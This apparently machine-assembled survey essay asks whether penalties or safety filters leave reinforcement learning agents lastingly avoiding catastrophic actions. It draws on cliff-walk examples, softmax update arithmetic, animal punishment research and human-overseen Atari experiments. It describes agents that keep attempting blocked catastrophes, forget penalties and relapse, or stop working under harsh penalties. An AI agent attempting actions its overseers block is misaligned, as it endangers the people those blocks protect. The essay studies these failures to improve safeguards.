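# Penalties, Blocking and the Lasting Avoidance of Catastrophic Actions in Learning Agents

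## The question and how lasting avoidance is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. This is a problem where an error can do serious harm, because an agent without prior knowledge learns that an action is disastrous by taking it, or by taking one much like it. Designers can let the agent act and penalise it afterwards, or they can block the action before it takes effect. Both can reduce the number of disasters during training. It is much less clear which of them leaves an agent that still avoids the action after the penalty or block is removed, or after training has moved on to something else. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals and people for about a century, but it is uncertain whether their findings apply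 to RL agents.

### A walk along a cliff

Teachers of reinforcement learning often use a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) built a version with four rows and twelve columns in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right one, with the cliff in between. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 30. The chance that the agent fails to move as intended is 2 per cent in the row beside the cliff, 80 per cent in the middle row and zero in the top row. The route beside the cliff takes 13 moves, while the route along the top takes 17, plus any extra moves needed to cross the middle row.

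The *state* is the square the agent stands on, the *actions* are the moves it can make, and the *reward* is the number it receives after each move. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A *value estimate*, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Naskar and colleagues used, the penalty of 30 for a fall counts as about 10.5 when the fall is ten steps ahead.

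Ordinary Q-learning, trained for 500 runs of the task with each of ten random seeds, favoured the short route beside the cliff. It was working as designed, because it maximises average return, and a small risk of losing 30 evidently lowered that average less than the detour did. Methods that weigh bad outcomes more heavily stayed further from the edge.

The agent has made a sensible trade-off if the fall stands for a scratched bumper, but not if it stands for a dead pedestrian. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit anyone.

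The cliff also shows why it matters whose behaviour an agent learns from. After each move, Q-learning nudges its estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor and α the size of the nudge. The "max" assumes that the agent will choose the best-looking action next, whatever it really does. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*: it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, including old recordings. A sister algorithm, SARSA, puts in the value of the action the agent actually takes next. That makes it *on-policy*, since it learns the worth of its own current behaviour, random exploratory moves included. On the cliff, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, explains, Q-learning settles on the edge and falls off now and then while exploring,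 whereas SARSA takes a safer path because its estimates include its own missteps.

SARSA's caution, though it looks like the better outcome, depends on the missteps that exploration causes. Rawat notes that if exploration falls to zero, slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action, SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning. On a cliff where only exploration causes falls, the agent would then gradually return to the edge, because the risk that kept it away would be gone.

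### Four training regimes

Suppose the policy selects action a in state s. A designer can decide separately whether that action reaches the environment and whether the agent is penalized for selecting it, which gives four regimes. In the table, c(s, a) is 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, λ is the size of the penalty, and φ is a block that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and leaves safe actions unchanged.

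| Regime | Action that takes effect | Reward the agent receives | Disasters in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | a | r(s, a) | Yes |
| Penalty only | a | r(s, a) − λc(s, a) | Yes |
| Silent block | φ(s, a) | r(s, φ(s, a)) | Only where the block fails |
| Block plus penalty | φ(s, a) | r(s, φ(s, a)) − λc(s, a) | Only where the block fails |

A good reward curve is not evidence that an agent is safe. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Without protection, it reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

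Under *penalty only*, the disaster happens and the agent loses reward for it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) interprets λ as a price. In the cliff walk, this means the agent can still step off the cliff and lose the reward.

A *silent block* prevents an action without penalizing the agent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the block as part of the environment. The agent receives the next state and reward from the replacement action, and nothing else in its training indicates that its action was replaced. This is current practice. For example, *FAITH* (2026), a method for complex systems, passes every proposed action through a safety filter and adds no safety term to the task reward. A designer can also block an action before the agent chooses, with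 an action mask that sets the forbidden action's probability to zero, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does at every training step.

*Block plus penalty* stops the action and penalizes the attempt. Saunders and colleagues used it on Atari games, where they replaced the reward with a penalty instead of subtracting the penalty from it. A human did the blocking at first, and later a classifier that imitated the human did it. Studies that run all four regimes side by side are the most useful for comparing them, and *CBF-RL* (2025) comes close to doing this. Its variants "Nominal", "Reward-only", "Filter-only" and "Dual" correspond to the four rows of the table.

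### Attempts and disasters

Disaster counts are not a useful way to compare these regimes while a block is on, because they don't measure what the agent has learned. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent behind a perfect filter stays safe under any sequence of policies that any RL algorithm might produce. Even an agent choosing actions at random would therefore have a disaster count of zero.

If the filter is imperfect, the number of disasters gives some information about how often the agent attempts the catastrophic action, but it also depends on how often the filter fails. It roughly equals the number of attempts times the share that the filter misses. An agent that makes a thousand attempts behind a filter that misses one in a thousand will cause about one disaster, and so will an unblocked agent that makes one attempt. The count doesn't distinguish these agents, although the first would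 probably be more dangerous once the filter is removed.

Researchers therefore need to count attempts, meaning choices of a catastrophic action whether or not a block stopped them. Saunders and colleagues did this for an agent playing Pong with a block in place. The agent caused no disasters but still attempted one about once in a hundred episodes. They treated that rate as an estimate of how often it would have caused disasters without the block. The rate is only an estimate because an agent that actually causes a disaster then encounters different states and learns from them.

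Attempts at a catastrophic action can be hard to count. The number of times a filter intervenes is a poor substitute, because a cautious filter also stops harmless actions. An action mask gives the forbidden action no chance of selection, so there are no attempts to count. An experimenter has to check the probability the policy would have given the action without the mask, or remove the mask and observe the agent. The count also depends on how often the agent has an opportunity to make an attempt. An agent that keeps to the top row makes no attempts at the edge because it never goes there, which prevents falls as long as the top row stays open. Measuring attempts per opportunity as well as per step would distinguish an agent that holds back at the edge from one that has only stayed away from it.

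Lasting avoidance matters if a filter fails or someone reuses a policy without one. Some designers would reply that attempts are harmless as long as the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues deploy policy and filter as a pair. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does too, and describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. In such a system, the attempt rate mainly affects how smoothly the system performs.

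### Four tests of durability

An agent shows lasting avoidance if its rate of attempting catastrophic actions stays near zero when its circumstances change. Four changes are worth testing separately, because an agent may keep avoiding these actions after one change but not after another.

One test of lasting avoidance is to remove the penalty and see whether the agent still avoids the catastrophic action. A policy normally chooses actions from states without seeing the reward, so removing the penalty after training has ended doesn't change the agent's behavior. The test is informative only if the agent keeps learning from the ordinary reward, and a result means little unless the experimenter reports how much further training the agent had.

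**Removing the block** can have an immediate effect, even on a policy that no longer learns, because the actions it used to stop now take effect. *CBF-RL* reports that its filter-only policy did well with the filter running and degraded markedly without it. The paper measured task success, which is coarser than a count of attempted catastrophic actions, but comparing the same policy with and without its filter is the right test.

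**Continued training** can weaken avoidance even if the penalty or block stays the same. An agent that avoids disasters stops producing examples of them, and a neural network can lose what it learned earlier once later training no longer includes it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting ("catastrophic" describes the loss of memory, not the agent's actions). An on-policy learner is exposed to it because its data come from its current policy, which now avoids disasters. An off-policy learner can store old disasters and train on them again. *FAITH* combines the two approaches, training the task policy on-policy and the filter from a store that keeps earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experience. This protects the filter's knowledge of the danger but does not put that knowledge into the task policy, which matters if the policy is ever used without the filter.

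One way to test whether avoidance lasts is to change the agent's surroundings by giving it a new map, different physics or a different appearance of the same danger. This matters because the agent may have learned to avoid a catastrophic action only in the squares, or against the background, where it trained. *CBF-RL* ran its policies in over 1,000 random test environments, with and without variation in the physics.

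A longer test can rule out lower attempt rates. If an agent makes no attempt in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true attempt rate is about 3/n. After a thousand trials without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about three per thousand, which may be far too high for a catastrophic action.

A durability test also needs a definition of failure. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* (2025), which concerns the treatment of severe problem behaviour, criticises the use of "relapse" for brief returns of the behaviour that continued treatment can remedy. The distinction is useful to therapists but transfers awkwardly to catastrophic actions, where even a single lapse is by definition unacceptable. The test should therefore record how soon the agent first attempts the action, as well as whether the rate of attempts stays up afterwards.

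### Terms from the study of animals

Reinforcement learning (RL) took some of its vocabulary from animal psychology. Rawat traces the idea of reinforcement to 1898 experiments in which Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and timed their escapes. Because of this shared history, comparisons between RL agents and animals are tempting but can easily be too loose.

In psychology, *punishment* is the suppression of a behaviour by an unpleasant outcome that the behaviour causes. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less once pressing also brings a shock. In *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) distinguish punishment from related kinds of learning by comparing the probability of harm when the animal makes the response with the probability when it does not. If responding makes harm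 more likely, the response is punished. If responding makes harm less likely, the animal can learn *active avoidance*, which is acting to escape harm. If responding makes no difference, the animal learns only to fear whatever signals the harm.

*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) describes the shuttle box, the usual apparatus for studying active avoidance. A tone warns the rat of a shock, and the rat prevents the shock by crossing into the other chamber. *Passive avoidance* means withholding a response to prevent harm. Refraining from a catastrophic action is passive avoidance, because one particular action does the damage and the agent can avoid it by doing almost anything else.

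Much of the classic research, however, used active-avoidance tasks like the shuttle box. Ball and Gunaydin find that few studies have compared active and passive avoidance directly, and that little is known about how passive avoidance works in the brain, probably because it is hard to find the neural signature of not acting. This gap matters because the two kinds of avoidance may not last equally well. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, active avoidance fades slowly once the danger has gone, whereas punished behaviour often returns rapidly. A rat's persistent avoidance in a shuttle box is therefore no reason to expect the same persistence from an agent that has learned to withhold an action.

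*Extinction* is the decline of a learned response when the outcome that supported it no longer follows. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* (2019) gives the example of a rat that runs down an alley for food and gradually stops running when the food is gone. The word can mislead when applied to punishment, because the response that fades is the animal's restraint. If an animal has been shocked for pressing a lever that delivers food, and the shocks stop while the food continues, it returns to pressing the lever. An RL agent is in the same position when its penalty has ended.

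*Relapse* is the return of a response that extinction or punishment had suppressed. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) defines several forms of relapse by what triggers them. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the surroundings where extinction took place. In reacquisition, it returns quickly because the old reward is available again. Spontaneous recovery requires only the passage of time, so it has no counterpart in a trained network whose weights are fixed.

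*Response prevention* can also be confused with blocking by a safety filter, but it stops a protective action rather than a dangerous one. The experimenter takes away the animal's means of avoidance, for instance by closing off the safe chamber, so that the animal stays with the warning tone and can find out that no shock follows.

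## How a penalty changes what an agent does

A penalty is a number, and its effect depends on how the learning rule uses it. This can be followed by hand in a task that ends after one choice. A safe action earns 1, an idle action earns 0, and a disastrous action earns 2 but brings a penalty of 100, for a net reward of −98. The disastrous action earns more than the safe one before the penalty because otherwise it would hardly need a penalty.

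### One penalised action in a value learner

With no later state to consider, the Q-learning update shrinks to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ].

Suppose all three estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1. The first disaster moves the estimate for the action that caused it a tenth of the way towards −98, to −9.8. A second would move it to −18.6, and the agent would need 44 disasters to bring the estimate within 1 per cent of the true value. But the action ranks last after just one disaster, so an agent that picks the highest estimate stops choosing it. A penalty of 3 would have had the same effect, since an estimate of −0.1 also ranks last.

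The penalty doesn't affect random exploration. If the agent picks at random in 10 per cent of its choices, it takes the disastrous action about once in 30 choices, however low its estimate of that action has fallen. Only reducing exploration makes these disasters rarer. Between disasters, an estimate stored in a table stays the same, while a neural network's estimate can change.

In longer tasks, the "max" in the full update limits how far back the penalty spreads. If the agent can still do something safe in the next state, the update uses the value of that safe action, so the penalty has no effect on the value of reaching that state. For example, if an agent near a cliff never slips, the penalty for falling makes stepping off a bad action without making it bad to walk along the edge.

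The penalty lowers the value of an earlier action when that action leads to a state with no safe action left. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. They call such a state irrecoverable. Every action in it leads to the collision, so even the best one eventually has a low value, and the next update then lowers the value of the action that led to that state.

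### The same action in a policy-gradient learner

Many current agents adjust their action probabilities directly instead of estimating values and picking the highest. The network gives each action a score z, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b).

No finite score gives a probability of exactly zero, so a softmax agent can always make another attempt.

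Learning depends on the *advantage* A(a). In a one-step task, as in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), this is the action's reward minus the average reward the current policy earns. After the agent chooses action c, the logits change as Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives, with η for the size of the step:

- the chosen action: Δz_c = η(1 − P_c)A
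- every other action o: Δz_o = −ηP_o A

The changes to the logits add up to zero, so the other actions gain whatever the disastrous action loses. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the update to an action's logit, averaged over all the choices the policy might make, is ηP(a)A(a). The table shows these updates, in units of η, for the three actions, first with equal probabilities and then with the disastrous action's probability at 0.001 and the rest split evenly between the other two.

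| Action | Net reward | Probability | Advantage | Expected update | Later probability | Later advantage | Later expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.333 | 33.3 | +11.1 | 0.4995 | 0.60 | +0.299 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.333 | 32.3 | +10.8 | 0.4995 | −0.40 | −0.201 |
| Disastrous | −98 | 0.333 | −65.7 | −21.9 | 0.001 | −98.4 | −0.098 |

When the probability of the disastrous action falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the expected correction to it falls from 21.9 to 0.098, a factor of about 220, although the penalty is the same. The expected correction falls because the agent rarely chooses the action and so is rarely corrected. At a probability of 0.001, a run of a thousand choices contains no disaster about 37 per cent of the time. Each correction is larger, however. One disaster lowers the action's logit by 98.3η at a probability of 0.001, compared with 43.8η at 0.5, in line with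 Li's finding that rarely chosen actions receive large updates.

Avoidance improves more and more slowly as the disastrous action becomes less likely. Once the safe action holds nearly all the remaining probability, each expected update changes the disaster's probability p by about −198ηp². One factor of p arises because the agent seldom tries the action, and the other because a softmax probability changes in proportion to its own size. At η = 0.01, reducing p from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes about 4,500 expected updates, and the next tenfold reduction takes about 45,000. A larger penalty speeds this up proportionally, but each tenfold reduction still takes about ten times as many updates as the one before.

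Some policy-gradient methods would make even less use of the penalty. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* also describes an update that ignores every action with a negative advantage. Under that rule, the disastrous action would become less likely only because better actions became more likely.

### Prohibition or price

In the three-action task, any penalty above 1 makes the disastrous action worth less than the safe one, so the best policy never takes the disastrous action. Raising the penalty from 1.5 to 100 changes only how fast the agent learns. This is true as long as the penalty immediately follows the disastrous action every time.

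A penalty may follow the action only some of the time, either because the overseer misses some disasters or because the action does harm only occasionally. If the penalty follows with probability q, it must exceed 1/q to make the action a bad choice. For example, a penalty of 100 is too small if it follows only one choice in 200. The expected penalty is then 0.5, so the action is worth 1.5 on average and the best policy takes it every time. Kushwaha and colleagues' interpretation of the penalty as a price fits this case well, because the agent gains more from the action than it loses in penalties on average.

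Delay has a similar effect because of discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives 44 steps later counts as less than 1, so the catastrophic action is again worth taking.

Thomas and colleagues work out how large a penalty must be to rule this out. They assume that outcomes are not random, that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a disaster follows at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. From then on the agent receives −C at every step. At best, the unsafe course earns r_max for H steps and −C ever after. At worst, the safe course earns r_min for ever. The safe course is certain to be better if

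C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty C must exceed 3.7 if the disaster comes within 10 steps, and 386 if it can take up to 50 steps.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for systems without randomness. If unavoidable failures always happen within some fixed time, any penalty above a certain finite size makes every optimal policy safe wherever safety is still possible. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can. The penalty they derive grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's time horizon.

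They illustrate this with a robot on a shelf and a deliberately misleading reward, which is negative on most of the shelf and positive while the robot falls. With a time horizon of 1, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 295 if it takes 5. In practice, this means penalising the earliest sign of failure, so that the robot loses reward when it crosses the edge and not only when it hits the floor.

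The penalty must be even larger when outcomes are random, because a careful agent may still meet with disaster. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate how large a penalty is needed for the best policy to make disasters as unlikely as the environment allows. It is the range of the ordinary rewards times D/C, where D is the longest time the task can be expected to take. C (not the penalty C above) measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending, from 1 for full control to 0 for none. With rewards between −1 and 0 and D equal to 10, the penalty is 10 under full control and 1,000 when C is 0.01.

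Massiani and colleagues use a two-action example to show that designers who accept a small risk cannot always choose a penalty that produces it. In the example, the overseer allows the risky action one time in ten. The best policy always takes the risk when the penalty is below 10 and never takes it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions are worth the same, so a policy that takes the risk every time scores as well as one that keeps to the limit. A penalty is therefore better suited to an action that must never happen than to one the overseer would allow occasionally.

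These thresholds describe the best possible policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values, since changing the value of one state then changes others. They also warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration. Thomas and colleagues found that simulated robots trained with a larger C committed substantially fewer safety violations but made slower progress on the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that large penalties lengthened training in a small grid with lava.

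### When the software changes the penalty

The penalty a designer specifies may not be the one used in the learning update. DQN, the deep Q-learning system that learned to play dozens of Atari games, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that clipping changes the objective. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but the clipped reward is 1, so the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much.

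Clipping does the same to penalties. If all the numbers in the three-action task are halved so that the ordinary rewards fit the clipping range, the safe action earns 0.5, the disastrous one earns 1, and the penalty is 50. If the penalty follows the disastrous action 5 per cent of the time, that action is worth −1.5 on average without clipping, and the agent should avoid it. With clipping, a penalised disaster counts as −1 instead of −49, which raises the average to 0.9. This is higher than the safe action's 0.5, so the best policy under the clipped reward is to take the disastrous action every time.

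Rescaling is less drastic but more common. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Its version of PPO scales rewards by a running measure of how much returns vary, usually clips the result to between −10 and 10, and then normalises the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

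Normalisation alone limits how much a penalty can do. In a batch of a thousand choices from the original task, with one disaster and the rest split evenly between safe and idle, the normalised advantage of the disaster is about −31.2 at a penalty of 100 and about −31.6 at a penalty of 1,000. The tenfold increase barely changes the disaster's advantage, but it raises the standard deviation by which the other advantages are divided. The gap between the safe and the idle action is therefore 2 in a batch without a disaster, 0.32 with a penalty of 100, and 0.03 with a penalty of 1,000. The larger penalty mostly makes it harder to learn that working is better than doing nothing.

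### When the agent stops trying

The table of expected updates shows an early sign of this problem. When all actions are equally likely, the idle action receives an update of +10.8 and the safe one +11.1. Because another action has a reward of −98, the idle action is reinforced almost as strongly as the safe one, even though it earns nothing. *Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (2020), a study of wireless networks, describes the same risk for a value learner. Negative rewards quickly taught its agent to avoid invalid actions, but a harsh punishment can lead a learner to treat any unpunished action as good enough.

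Huang and Ontañón tested how the size of the penalty affects agents in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Most commands in this game are invalid, for instance because they address an empty square. The researchers trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives averages over four runs on the two smallest maps. The error columns show how often per episode the agent selected a unit it could not command.

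| Penalty | Return, 4 × 4 map | Errors, 4 × 4 map | Return, 10 × 10 map | Errors, 10 × 10 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.25 | 5.09 | 0.25 | 193.05 |
| 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the smallest map, the lightest penalty resulted in the full return of 40 with almost no errors, while the heaviest resulted in no errors and no return. Huang and Ontañón attribute this to discouraged exploration, and the timing supports their explanation. Agents with the heaviest penalty earned their first point after 0.53 per cent of training, almost as early as those with the lightest (0.51 per cent), so they had found the reward before they stopped collecting it.

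An untrained agent on the smallest map has about a 2 in 16 chance of selecting a usable unit, so it makes about 175 errors in a 200-step episode of random choices. A penalty of 0.01 per error subtracts less than 2 points in total, which a few successful harvests can make up. A penalty of 1 per error subtracts about 175 points, more than four times what a fully trained agent earns. The agent can avoid this whole loss immediately by issuing only harmless commands.

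On the larger map, agents failed even without a penalty, making nearly 200 errors per episode and hardly ever reaching a reward. The penalties removed the errors but didn't help the agents reach rewards. Agents with an action mask scored 40 on every map, but they made many errors once the mask was removed.

In a second case, from computer security, *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) trained an attacking agent on an undefended simulated network, where the software replaced each invalid action with a random valid one. The trained agent scored 0 with a penalty of 1 for each invalid choice and 283 without the penalty.

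These experiments on invalid moves can show only a limited amount about catastrophic actions, because the game discards an invalid command and carries on. The great majority of commands a beginner tries are also invalid, so the penalty applies to almost any attempt to act. Catastrophic actions are usually a small minority, so an agent can avoid them and still do a great deal. The risk of inaction is more serious where useful actions are close to catastrophic ones, as on a narrow path beside a cliff.

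### Suppression in places the agent has never been

A penalised action is often bad in one place and necessary in another. Zabounidis and colleagues describe an agent in a corridor that leads to a staircase. The command "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the same network weights set the probability of "descend" at the staircase, it falls there too, and by the time the agent arrives, it has almost stopped choosing the one command it needs. The analysis also covers catastrophic actions, because its definition of an invalid action includes actions such as moving into lava.

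Their theorem concerns a softmax policy whose logits are a weighted sum of features, z_a(s) = φ(s)·w_a. The vector φ(s) describes the state, and each action has its own weights w_a. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the activity of the last layer before the output. The theorem considers a state s* that the agent has not yet visited and where action a is valid, and it needs two conditions to hold until the agent gets there:

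- At every visited state, the action is worse than the best valid alternative by some margin.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where c(s) is the action's probability times the size of its negative advantage, and E averages over visited states.

Each update then lowers the action's logit at s* by κ = η φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)]. If K is the sum of these reductions and the policy began with equal probabilities for n actions, then

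P(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K)/n.

The proof uses the fact that the logit changes add up to zero. This keeps the sum in the softmax denominator from falling below its starting level, so a drop in the action's own logit lowers its probability without a smaller denominator offsetting it.

The bound decays exponentially in K, but K need not grow at a steady rate. Each reduction contains the action's current probability at the visited states, and this probability shrinks as training succeeds, as it did in the three-action task. However, K doesn't have to be large. With 43 actions, a K of about 5.4 is enough to lower the bound from 0.023 to 0.0001.

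A fall of that size occurred in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. In a second game, the probability of opening a door when one could be opened fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001. Inside the networks, the features of states where an action was valid remained correlated with those of states where it was not, which supports the second condition.

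Craftax imposes no penalty for an invalid action. The agent wastes a turn, while other actions earn reward. The measurement therefore shows that suppression can spread without an explicit penalty, as long as the action does worse than the alternatives. The door-opening game did give a penalty of 0.01 for some invalid actions. According to the theorem's formula, a penalty makes the advantage more negative and each reduction larger, so suppression should spread much faster with a penalty of 100, but these experiments did not test a penalty that large.

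Many policy-gradient methods add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, but this common safeguard offers little protection against suppressing an action. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the bonus keeps the suppressed action's probability at or above exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1 and the settings Huang and Ontañón used, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this minimum is exp(−10,000), which is effectively zero.

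When an agent learns to avoid an action in one place, it also tends to avoid it in new surroundings, which helps if the action is catastrophic everywhere but does harm if the agent needs the action in some places. Changing the size of the penalty can't make the agent avoid the action only where it is catastrophic. The network has to represent the safe and dangerous states differently, and an agent that never tries the action where it is useful gets little evidence that the states differ.

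Such avoidance can last a long time without being permanent. In Craftax, the probability of "descend" stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames and recovered only once the agent reached staircases often enough to learn the command's value. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) explains the delay. Under softmax policy gradients, an action with a probability near zero receives only small updates even when it is the best one available, so it needs many steps to recover. A disastrous action is in a similar position after its penalty ends. In the three-action task, removing the penalty makes the disaster the best choice again, with a reward of 2 against 1, but at a probability of 0.001 its expected update is only between 0.001η and 0.002η. The agent would keep avoiding the action for a while, mainly because it rarely tries it.

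## Why agents return to penalised actions as they keep learning

An agent can also return to a penalised action while the penalty is still in force. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders, first author of *Trial without Error*, gives the example of a self-driving car in training that learns to avoid people only after running some over and being penalised many times. Almost all its later experience is of driving without hitting anyone, and the network eventually loses what it learned from the collisions. The car then has to hit a few more people to learn it again, and this repeats for as long as training continues. Saunders notes that in practice someone would halt the training after the first collision.

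### How the examples disappear

Many agents learn from small random batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The agent that played Space Invaders for Saunders and colleagues had a buffer of one million steps and drew 32 at a time. Suppose such an agent causes 100 disasters early in training and then none. When the buffer is full and still holds all 100, about one batch in 310 contains a disaster. A million steps later, newer experience has replaced them all and no batch contains one. An unlimited buffer would keep the disasters, but they would make up a shrinking share of it. After ten million steps, about one batch in 3,100 would contain one. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, make the same point about uniform sampling from all past experience. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025)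 reports high and unstable forgetting with small buffers, but better results at intermediate sizes than at larger ones.

The missing examples wouldn't matter to an agent that uses a lookup table, because each action in each state has its own entry, which stays the same until the agent takes that action in that state again.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so updating it on one batch of states also changes its outputs for other states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes churn. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical set-up, such as DQN on Atari games, a few updates changed the highest-valued action in a large fraction of states.

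In the cliff walk, churn can make a fatal action attractive again. Moving down is fatal from most squares beside the cliff, but it is the right move in the last column, directly above the goal. An agent that has learned the route along the top moves down that column in every run, so training keeps reinforcing the move there. If the network represents the neighbouring squares similarly, its preference for moving down rises in those squares too. Zabounidis and colleagues described the reverse effect, in which suppression spreads.

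The penalty can't correct this drift until the agent tries the action, so the action's probability can rise from tiny to much higher before then. Then the agent falls, the penalty lowers the probability, and the new examples begin to age too. This can happen even if the task stays the same. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that, within most individual games, learning in one part of the game interfered with learning in another.

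### Three Atari games and a human overseer

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a penalty alone could keep an agent away from disasters over a long training run. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the team designated one outcome in each of three games as unacceptable. A last-moment correction could avert each of these outcomes.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action |
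|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again |

For the first 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked and penalised catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "blocker", on the human's decisions and set its threshold to catch every catastrophe if possible, accepting some false alarms. The blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

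At first, a human also blocked the comparison agent's catastrophic actions. After that, the agent received penalties but was not blocked. The penalty exceeded any agent's best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the software clipped all rewards, including penalties.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game. The penalty greatly reduced the total, but the disaster rate didn't appear to be heading for zero in any game. Agents with the blocker caused no disasters in Pong or Space Invaders, and their death rate in Road Runner was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. They also improved faster than the penalised agents and reached much higher scores, so blocking didn't appear to slow learning.

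The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Later experience could overwrite what the agents' networks had learned, but not what the blocker had learned, because its training was over.

### What the Pong agent kept attempting

To find out why the penalised agent kept causing catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the agent that was *both blocked and penalised* attempted catastrophic actions. After it had mastered Pong, they varied whether its network kept learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

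| Network | Choice of action | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | Random draw from the policy | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Still learning | Most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Fixed | Random draw from the policy | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Fixed | Most probable action | 0 (0) |

Adding a block to the penalty therefore did not stop the agent from forgetting to avoid catastrophic actions. It still needed reminders, but these came from blocked attempts instead of actual catastrophes.

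Random choice can't be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued raised the rate of attempted catastrophic actions to about one in 13 episodes. The rate fell only when learning was stopped. It may have risen without randomness because the agent then takes a catastrophic action every time it rates that action highest, until an update corrects the rating.

Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, a change of about 20 in log-odds. The results for the fixed network therefore depend partly on when the researchers stopped training it. A network saved when this probability was high could go on attempting catastrophes indefinitely, so anyone who stops training to preserve avoidance should test the saved policy before using it.

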